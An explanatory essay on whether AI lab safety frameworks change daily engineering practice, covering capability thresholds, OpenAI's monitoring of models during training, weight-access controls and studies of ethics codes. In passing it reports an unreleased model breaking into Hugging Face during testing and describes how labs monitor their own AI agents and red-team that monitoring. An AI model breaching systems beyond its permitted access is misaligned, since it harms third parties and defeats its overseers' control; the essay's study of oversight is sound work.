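# Do published AI lab safety policies change what engineers do day to day?

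## What the policies say and what would count as a change in practice

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents about how they will keep those systems safe. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers set out in advance which test results would call for which precautions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such a policy, and that four more have joined them since.

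A safety policy can be carefully drafted without changing how a company trains, tests and releases models, though even a vague policy can settle an argument in a meeting. Judging whether a policy has changed practice requires knowing what it commits the company to and which decisions inside the company it could alter.

### Three kinds of document

A "safety policy" is any published document in which an AI company says how it will keep its systems safe. The most detailed kind is the safety framework, which ties tests for dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as output filters, monitoring, or protection against theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, says the company does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has reduced the risks enough.

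Internal review procedures specify who inside the company must examine a model before release and who makes the final decision. They are often part of a framework. At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations". A board committee oversees those decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant development and release decisions and receives reports that colleagues have broken the policy. That officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

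An ethics charter states values or principles without naming a test, threshold or required action. OpenAI (2026) opens its public policy agenda this way, with a mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity" and five principles, beginning with "Democratization". An engineer can agree with all of it and still not know whether to spend another week testing a model. It is also hard for an outsider to name an act that would clearly breach such a clause.

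### From test to release decision

Under a safety framework, if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon with catastrophic potential.

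Nobody can test for that directly, so companies use stand-ins such as question sets written with biologists, or trials that compare novices working with and without the model. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Some of these tests can help rule out the dangerous ability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it. The company then looks at further evidence, including red-teaming (experts trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model) and more expensive outside evaluations, and reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment". In some cases where it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it.

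Once a model crosses a threshold, the safeguards apply. For the biological threshold above, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (smaller models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls. OpenAI has two levels. It requires safeguards before release for a model at "High" and during development for a model at "Critical", whether or not it plans to release the model. The release decision comes last. If the remaining risk is still too high, the company doesn't release the model until it has added further measures.

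OpenAI went through this sequence in the summer of 2026 with Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have Critical cyberattack abilities, and it tightened monitoring. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had persuaded the company that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued for a still earlier gate that would require structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

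Not every framework contains the whole chain. In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, all describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven address whether testers must draw out the model's full abilities, and if testers don't, a reassuring score is weak evidence of safety. A framework with safeguards but no threshold doesn't specify which capabilities would trigger action, so an engineer could follow it for years without getting a test result that required anyone to stop.

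In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the link between the thresholds in its policy and the measures it commits to. The policy now has one column for measures the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and another for more demanding measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so the measures listed for a threshold can go beyond what the company has promised to do.

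### How many companies have one

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also count twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) count "at least 12" in *International AI Safety Report* and note that the total more than doubled during 2025.

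METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, covers the remaining signatories of the Seoul commitments. Six of them had published no framework, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. IBM had summarized the governance practices it already followed, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes a set of grades called the *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2026 index, it was still urging Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) to publish a full framework.

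The number of companies with published safety policies is now weaker evidence that companies chose to write them, because lawmakers in California and the European Union expect large developers to have one. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet their rules and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* alongside it.

### The decisions a policy could touch

After a lab adopts a safety policy, its staff still make many small technical choices before releasing a model, such as which evaluations to run and how long to spend on them. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished the latest round three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving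 those out saves time, but it can make a model look less capable than it is.

Another choice is whether to monitor a model while it is still in training. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on the training runs it considered riskiest. Then, during testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

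OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the replacement in unusual detail. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token (word fragment) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system pages the safety, security and research teams about any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A research team short of computing power therefore has a reason to leave the monitoring off unless a rule requires it.

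Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, and they can also screen the finished model's output. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the training data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. For screening output, Anthropic designed classifiers that update their score with each token, so the filter can stop an answer before it is complete. Someone still has to choose the score at which the filter does this, and a stricter setting will also block more answers to harmless chemistry questions.

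Lab policies also cover access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed ending standing high-privilege access to them. An employee who needed the weights would give a justification, get a colleague's approval, confirm with a hardware key, and receive temporary access with only the permissions needed. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by more than one person, and detailed logging. Under these controls, a researcher who used to open a file directly may have to request access and wait.

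The public sees decisions about launch dates. Anthropic, for instance, paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Labs also change schedules in ways customers cannot see. OpenAI's August changes included a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for release.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so "what engineers do" has to include what they tell AI agents to do, which systems they let the agents access, and how closely they check the results. The companies have begun to address this. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes reviews of code changes, sandboxes (sealed-off environments in which a model can run code) and a review before the company deploys a new model internally. Anthropic also plans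 to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for insider threats, including threats from its own AI systems.

If someone builds a written rule into an agent's instructions or permissions, it can take effect without any engineer having read the policy. The rule can also fail to take effect when an engineer who knows the policy well gives a test to an agent that has no instruction to follow it.

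### Compliance and counterfactual effect

Compliance means that practice meets the policy's requirements, whatever the reason. Counterfactual effect is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the policy. For a decision about a quantity, such as days of testing, let *R* be the number of days the policy requires, *A* the number the company spent, and *B* the number it would have spent without the policy. The company complies if *A* is at least *R*, and the counterfactual effect is *A* − *B*.

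Whether a lab complies with a policy doesn't show whether the policy changed what the lab did. Suppose a policy requires ten days of testing. If a lab tests for ten days and would have done so anyway, it complies fully, but the policy has no effect. If a lab tests for eight days and would otherwise have tested for two, it breaks the policy, but the policy has added six days of testing. A company can publish the time required (*R*) and the time it actually spent (*A*), but nobody can observe the time it would have spent without the policy (*B*). Researchers must infer *B* from what the company did before the policy, what similar companies do without one, or accounts from people who took part in the decision.

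OpenAI's monitoring shows how hard it is to rule out that a lab would have done the same thing without its policy. The company's two stated reasons for its August 2026 changes were the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical threshold. The breach alone could have led a company to monitor its models more closely, even without a framework. A narrower part of the change is more likely to be an effect of the policy. OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for every model at or above the level of Sol, an earlier model. For Astra alone, it extended the requirement to all use of the model with tools after making the Critical determination. OpenAI's stated reasoning also ties this extra monitoring to the threshold. Even so, a company whose model had just broken into someone else's systems might have monitored its strongest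 model this closely without a threshold.

A lab can also follow the wording of a rule and miss its purpose. For example, a lab that tested every three months but never let the model reason step by step would keep to the schedule and learn little about what the model can do. Nearly the reverse happened in Anthropic's first year, when, Anthropic says, the three-day delay gave its teams time to improve the tests. Someone who only counted missed deadlines would mark that round as a failure and overlook the missing test techniques, which look like the more serious gap, although Anthropic judged that all of its lapses posed minimal risk. The outside review that Anthropic now commissions about once a year has the same limit, since under the policy it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would be good evidence that Anthropic had complied with the policy, but it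 wouldn't show what effect the policy had.

Some policies are written to describe existing practice. One stated aim of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is "to document our current technical and organizational processes". To the extent that it does so, the company complies almost fully on the day of publication, but the policy changes almost nothing because the company was already doing what it wrote down. The policy could still have an effect later if publication makes a practice harder to drop when a deadline tightens. Anthropic has tried to make its safeguards harder to drop in this way. Once one of its periodic risk reports describes a safeguard, the company undertakes either to keep its practice in line with the description or to report noteworthy departures. If this works, a safeguard that might have been dropped stays in place, and an outsider would have trouble noticing the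 effect.

### Why the evidence is scarce

Most of what outsiders know about daily practice comes from the companies or from people who have left them, and both have an interest in how it is described. Companies hold the records and choose which to release. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic publicly set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match the combined efforts of its outside bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as met on 6 October 2026. This is useful evidence of compliance, but it comes from the company being judged, and it doesn't show whether the team would have built the same system on the same schedule without a public date. Former employees can describe meetings that no company report mentions, but they are a self-selected group and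 have no direct knowledge of what happened after they left.

Outside graders work mostly from the same material. The Future of Life Institute drew on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies in its index answered. It concluded that the gap between reassuring messages and conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Outsiders may have no ready way to check even simple facts, such as whether a safety team still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

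Anthropic and OpenAI have given a few independent reviewers more access. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, and early in 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, under rules that provide for discussions with employees. These arrangements depend on the company's cooperation and are meant to assess whether safeguards work. Companies seldom publish records of the earlier internal decisions that could show why they built a safeguard, or whether they would have built it without a policy.

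## Whether reading a code changes what a developer decides

Because lab records are so limited, most of the direct evidence on what written rules do comes from studies of people who work elsewhere. Researchers have mainly tested the simplest way a policy could affect daily work, in which a person reads the text, remembers it when a decision comes up, and chooses differently because of it. But a developer may never open the document, may read it without noticing that it applies to the task at hand, or may notice and make the same choice they would have made anyway.

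Experiments have a large advantage over company records because they let researchers estimate something nobody can observe inside an AI lab, which is what people who read a code would have decided without it. Researchers show the code to a random half of a group and use the other half's decisions as the estimate.

### An experiment with software developers

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, ran such a test on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society. The ACM adopted a code in 1972, updated it in 2018, and intends it to be a basis for ethical decisions.

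The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. For 78 of them, the briefing described the ACM code as the backbone of the company's culture, showed a short version and linked to the full text. The other 90 read only that strong ethical standards were the company's backbone. Everyone then answered the same 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option.

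Most of the vignettes came from questions developers had posted on an online forum, about topics such as collecting user data or being honest with a customer. The researchers favoured dilemmas that had divided a pilot group, because a code adds nothing when the choice is obvious.

One vignette resembled a real dispute in which an engineer at Waymo, a self-driving car company, took its code home and later joined a competitor. The participant could download data to a personal hard drive and continue the work at home, or stay later at the office. Among professionals, 41 of the 49 who saw the ACM code of ethics chose to stay, as did 47 of the 56 who did not see it (84% in both groups). Since so many chose the cautious option without seeing the code of ethics, it had little room to improve their decisions.

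One vignette was modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an inspection. Participants had to decide whether to create similar test-evading software. According to the published response counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics would have built it, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see the code.

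McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or for professionals. Excluding the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page did not change the result.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. On a question that divides people evenly, groups of 49 and 56 give a four in five chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points, and less chance of detecting anything smaller. The researchers' correction for running many tests makes detection harder still. In the vignette about user data, 15 of the 29 students who saw the code (52%) picked one of the two actions, compared with 12 of the 34 who did not see it (35%). A company would care about a real difference of that size, but in groups this small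 it could easily be chance.

The comparison group also received a vague ethical message, so the study measured the effect of adding the ACM code to a general statement about ethics. Some participants in both groups may already have known the code. Of the 105 professionals, 39 knew before the study that the ACM had one.

The participants also answered alone, with nothing at stake, and reported what they would do. At work, a developer might use a code mainly in an argument with someone else, as a reason to refuse an instruction or ask for more time. A questionnaire filled in alone cannot measure that use. The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is stronger than the evidence supports. Murphy-Hill's statement in the release that the team was "unable to find any effect" is more accurate.

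The researchers did find one difference when they asked participants whether they had recognized any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have built the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = .013), and McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from well-known cases than from principles. But students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who followed the news may have differed in other ways, such as paying more attention to the consequences of engineering decisions. In a short review of the experiment, *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, Anandayuvaraj (2022) also notes that this sample was small. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the same comparison can't be made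 for experienced developers.

### Why studies of company codes disagree

Research on codes in other industries goes back decades and covers far more people, but the results conflict. Kaptein and Schwartz, in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), reviewed 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35% found codes effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could be counterproductive.

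Part of the explanation is that the researchers studied different things. Some defined a code as a set of specific rules, others as a statement of values. Some asked whether codes reduced fraud, others whether they improved a company's reputation. Many recorded only whether a company had a code, not what the code contained. Kaptein and Schwartz cite a study of codes and social diversity in which the researchers had not checked whether the codes mentioned diversity.

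Questionnaires generally produced more favourable results than other methods, and 61% of the studies asked people for their perceptions of practice. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code, but a manager can be satisfied with a code that nobody uses. Only four studies used more objective records, such as legal actions or the amount of misconduct. The largest of these that the review describes covered 485 American manufacturers and found a slight, non-significant relationship between having a code and breaking the law less often. Even a clear relationship would have been hard to interpret, because companies that fear legal action have an extra reason to write a code.

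Studies of students tended to be less favourable to codes. Kaptein and Schwartz think this is because many of these studies measured decisions immediately after participants had read the text, which they call "a rather simplistic approach". A code might work slowly, through training and repeated discussion. The same criticism applies to the later ACM experiment, including its professional participants. Kaptein had also helped more than 40 companies develop codes as a consultant, although the review does little to promote codes.

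One of the more encouraging results in the review comes from Kaptein's own study, with a co-author, of Schiphol, the Amsterdam airport. Damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25% six months after the airport introduced a code. Vehicle damage is a better measure than people's opinions of the code, but the study only compared one organization before and after, so something else that changed in those six months could have caused the drop.

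Two experiments in the review suggest that the behaviour of superiors matters a good deal. In the first, 165 business students made simulated decisions about paying kickbacks. Those who had received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those whose letter did not mention ethics. In the second, a boss asked participants to sign a report that wrongly showed a large profit and to destroy the real figures. One group learned that the company's code offered amnesty to an employee who told the boss's superior the truth, while the other learned that the code did not cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%.

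The researchers who ran the second experiment concluded that codes are not really effective. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment showed only that a manager has more influence than a code. Their reply is fair but not very reassuring about safety policies, since an employee is most likely to need a policy when a manager wants something that conflicts with it.

When codes do seem to work, the most common factor is enforcement. In one exercise with students, codes had an effect only when the company attached sanctions to them. In a 1994 survey, a code without supporting measures worsened employees' perceptions of ethical behaviour at work, while a code combined with ethics training and an ethics office improved them. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) compared the existence of a code with its content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and how far senior and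 local managers built it into the organization. Together these factors explained 32% of observed unethical behaviour, but the existence of a code explained very little.

*Good apples in good barrels*, a paper on how conscientious people respond to codes, reports similar findings from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many separate studies. These findings suggest that strong enforcement reduces unethical behaviour, but only a limited number of studies support that conclusion. Companies that enforce a code strictly may also be better managed in other respects, so enforcement may not explain all of the benefit.

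### Moral reminders and signatures

A code could also work by reminding people of what they already believe. People who value honesty might behave more honestly if reminded of it at the right moment. Two well-known findings seemed to support this idea for about a decade, but researchers who later repeated the experiments did not get the same results.

The first was a 2008 experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely with 229 participants. Some participants wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books they had read in high school. They all then had a few minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to 10 in a series of grids, and two people drawn at random would receive $10 for each grid they reported solving. Afterward, half of the participants tore out and kept their worksheet, so they could exaggerate their score without anyone finding out.

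Among people who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled the commandments claimed 2.77. When cheating was impossible, the averages were nearly equal, at 3.06 and 3.12. Recalling the commandments appeared to eliminate the cheating.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants. They published their protocol in advance, and the original researchers approved it. In the main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, participants who could cheat reported 0.11 more solved grids after recalling the commandments than after listing books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so a reduction as large as the original 1.45 is very unlikely.

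Recalling scripture before a number puzzle is very different from reading a safety policy before a model release. But the replication undermines the general idea that a brief moral prompt reliably improves conduct, and the ACM participants received roughly that kind of prompt.

The second finding came from Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman, who reported in 2012 that people filled in tax and insurance forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before entering the information, than at the bottom. The result was attractive because moving the signature costs nothing, and government agencies adopted the change.

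The same five researchers and two others tested it again in *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). They reported no effect in five related experiments, or in a direct repetition of one of the original experiments with 1,235 participants. They concluded that signing first is unlikely to be a simple way to make reporting more honest. Data Colada, a blog whose authors check published behavioural research, then presented evidence of fraud in the field experiment data from the 2012 paper, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

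These experiments compared a signature at the top with one at the bottom, so they cannot show whether asking for a signature helps. But they give a lab no good reason to expect more honest reports if its staff sign a pledge before writing up test results.

### A safety document for a team of AI agents

Written instructions did better in an experiment with AI systems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why a team of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model, and what would fix it. In one task, the agents used 400 patient records to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

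The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for savings. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

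In the standard team, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and eight coding agents each wrote one part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, this team scored 59 percentage points below a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

The researchers then changed how the team worked. In one version, the project manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and gave it to every coder along with the assignment. In another, the project manager made one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. A third version combined the two. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times.

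In a second task with a similar design, agents built a program to recommend news articles. They had to limit misinformation while attracting as many views as possible. The table shows how each arrangement changed the safety score relative to the standard team, averaged across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task (percentage points) | News task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
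| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Document and lead together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused these differences. But the differences are averages, and the effects varied widely by task and model. On the sepsis task, the document raised the score by about 54 points with Mythos Preview but by only 5 to 16 points with the other models. On the news task, the lead's small gain was not statistically significant, and teams running on Mythos Preview scored slightly lower with the document than without it.

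The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Coders in the standard team often finished their own part without running the complete program on real data, so nobody discovered how many patients it missed. When these coders did discover harm, they were less likely than a single agent to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted statistically for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. These behaviours explained much less on the news task. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so the percentages are weaker evidence than the overall effects. They infer that the document made each coder more cautious within its own part of the program.

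Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, which is how an ethics charter typically addresses everyone. Giving one agent the responsibility and the authority to act on it worked better, at least on the sepsis task.

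A third set of tests gave partial support. Teams of agents wrote consulting proposals for ten scenarios, ranging from waste management at a car plant to evading sanctions, and another AI model graded the proposals on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead was enough to raise the team's score above a single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. With some of the other models, there was little difference between teams and single agents before these additions.

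The agents are poor stand-ins for human developers. Models are trained to follow instructions closely, and each coder received the document along with its task, whereas a person may have read a policy months earlier or not at all. The document also dealt with the system the team was building, while the ACM code covers all of computing. Either difference could explain why written text helped here and not in the ACM experiment. All five models came from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme funded the work. Better scores on safety went with worse scores on the business goal.

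Still, the result suggests that adding a safety specification to agents' instructions may change what the agents build, even if reading it would not have changed the engineer's own decisions.

### From individual readers to lab policies

The findings on individual readers suggest a pessimistic argument about AI labs:

1. Reading a code does not change what individual developers decide.
2. A lab's safety policy is a code of this kind.
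3. A policy can change the work only by changing what individual readers decide.
4. Therefore, lab safety policies do not change the work.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. There is fair evidence that reading a code changes nothing when the code is general, read only briefly and not enforced. The claim is too strong for all codes, because the ACM experiment could have missed a moderate effect and the research on company codes doesn't rule out that people respond to a code that managers enforce.

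It is reasonable to compare a safety policy to the ACM code if the policy is an ethics charter. Someone who reads that a lab wants AI to benefit all of humanity is in much the same position as the participants who read the ACM code. But an employee can often follow a safety framework by checking whether someone has run a test and put a safeguard in place, without resolving a moral dilemma. McNamara and colleagues did not test instructions of that sort.

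A policy can affect engineers who haven't read it, because a company can require approval before work proceeds. An engineer at Anthropic who has never opened the policy still has to wait when a release needs the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval. The argument's clearest flaw is therefore its claim that a policy must work through individual readers.

Budgets can have a similar effect. Once managers have set aside computing power for monitoring, researchers no longer have to choose between monitoring and a faster experiment each time they start a run. A policy can also create jobs. A person whose job is to test safeguards will spend the week doing so, while a colleague who only agrees that testing matters may have other deadlines. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment is a small example, though that experiment used AI agents.

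A sceptic can answer that people still operate the gates. Someone has to read the policy and judge whether an ambiguous test result crosses a threshold, and OpenAI's leaders can reject their own safety committee's advice. The evidence about individual readers therefore matters for the few employees who interpret the rules, especially if their superiors want to release the model. Unlike the participants in the experiments, these employees work with the text repeatedly and colleagues can quote it back to them. That could help the policy influence their decisions, but none of these experiments tested people in that position.

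The argument's failure removes one reason to think that lab policies have no effect, but it doesn't show that they have an effect. A company can announce an approval step or a safety role and still let its staff work as before. Researchers who study organizations call this decoupling.

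## Why some written rules are adopted but not followed

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan used the idea of decoupling to explain why organizations keep formal rules that have little to do with how they work. They argued that organizations adopt the rules outsiders expect because they need the approval of groups such as governments, funders and the public. Following all of the rules would get in the way of the work, so managers keep the stated goals vague and avoid looking closely at what staff do. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a formal structure to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

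AI companies also have a motive to adopt rules without following them. Governments expect a leading developer to have a safety policy, but following it can delay a product. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett has argued that pausing development costs so much that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially. He wants them to set up internal audit teams to check compliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

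### Two kinds of gap

In the simplest kind of decoupling, people don't do what the rule says. This probably happened with some of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which included protecting unreleased model weights and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio et al.) cites a study that found companies had kept their commitments unevenly, doing best on marking content and worst on securing weights. The study relied on public evidence, so a company that protected its weights without describing how could still have scored badly.

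Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that researchers had concentrated on this gap between policy and practice and neglected another, which they called means-ends decoupling. In that case, an organization follows a rule faithfully but gets no closer to the rule's purpose. A mild AI example comes from the first year of Anthropic's policy, when some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model.

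Bromley and Powell thought means-ends decoupling, in which companies follow rules that don't achieve their purpose, was becoming more common. When outsiders demand transparency, a company looks dishonest if it ignores its own rule but can still look responsible if it follows an ineffective one. Bromley and Powell expected the problem to be worst where outcomes are hard to measure.

Both kinds of decoupling differ from redundancy, in which a lab follows a useful rule but would have done the same without it.

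A company may fail to follow its written policy without intending to. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the company, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

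A policy's text doesn't show either kind of gap, but outside graders often have little other evidence. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA's framework 75% for having a strong risk culture, citing a passage that promises to embed risk-aware practices "into the daily work of engineers, researchers, and product managers". A company could publish that sentence without its engineers changing how they work.

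### What staff at technology companies described

Four interview studies conducted between 2016 and 2022 help explain how these gaps arise. All four came before the first AI safety framework, and they deal more with privacy, fairness and ethics than with dangerous capabilities.

Sometimes the people who build the product never hear about the rule. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had interviewed chief privacy officers, who described placing privacy staff in business units and adding privacy checkpoints to the design process. Waldman (2018), in *Designing Without Privacy*, asked similar questions of the people who design products. He interviewed nearly 80 technologists over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, and his article draws on those who had worked for high-tech companies, along with 14 lawyers at private firms. At many of the companies, the privacy officers' tools either did not exist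 or went unused. Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined, including one who had watched a five-minute video.

Waldman also heard about privacy reviews at Google that changed little. Google set up a privacy team in 2010 whose members were supposed to work inside design teams, but former employees described something closer to a separate department that cleared products at the end and mainly asked whether anyone could hack them. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

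Waldman does not present his interviewees as representative, but the contrast between the two sets of interviews is a reason for caution about relying on the people who write a policy. They can sincerely describe a programme that engineers have never encountered. He also found that companies that had faced strong action from regulators did better at building privacy into their products. Google does not fit that finding well, since it had settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over its privacy practices and still, by these accounts, ended up ticking boxes.

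Staff know about other rules, but carrying them out is nobody's official job. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019, all of whom worked on reducing harm from AI products. Fourteen did only this work, and 11 volunteered on top of their official jobs. Their organizations usually acted only under outside pressure, so some interviewees got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch. Many volunteers struggled to fit this work into their performance reviews.

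Ali and colleagues studied people whose job was to promote AI ethics. They observed about 40 hours of talks and workshops in 2022 and conducted 25 interviews, four of them with machine learning staff who did not specialize in ethics. Coworkers were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but product teams were working towards launch dates and often consulted them only after training a model, when changes were expensive. Companies rewarded growth and revenue, and one intern had to find evidence that making a product safer would lose the company less money than leaving it alone. He never saw any that strong. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

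Because these staff had little formal authority, they took personal risks when they objected. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, with no protection if he did. Interviewees said people from marginalized backgrounds felt this pressure more. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who declined could have been more or less critical than those interviewed.

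When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. The capability thresholds in safety frameworks are an attempt to answer that kind of question in advance.

Even engineers who recognize a problem may be unable to do anything about it. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who had ethical concerns about software and interviewed 21 of them. Concerns were harder to resolve when they threatened more of the business. One engineer reported a problem with construction crane simulations, and the company investigated and found a data entry error. When the same engineer objected to a rounding rule that would have wrongly denied people insurance, the client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

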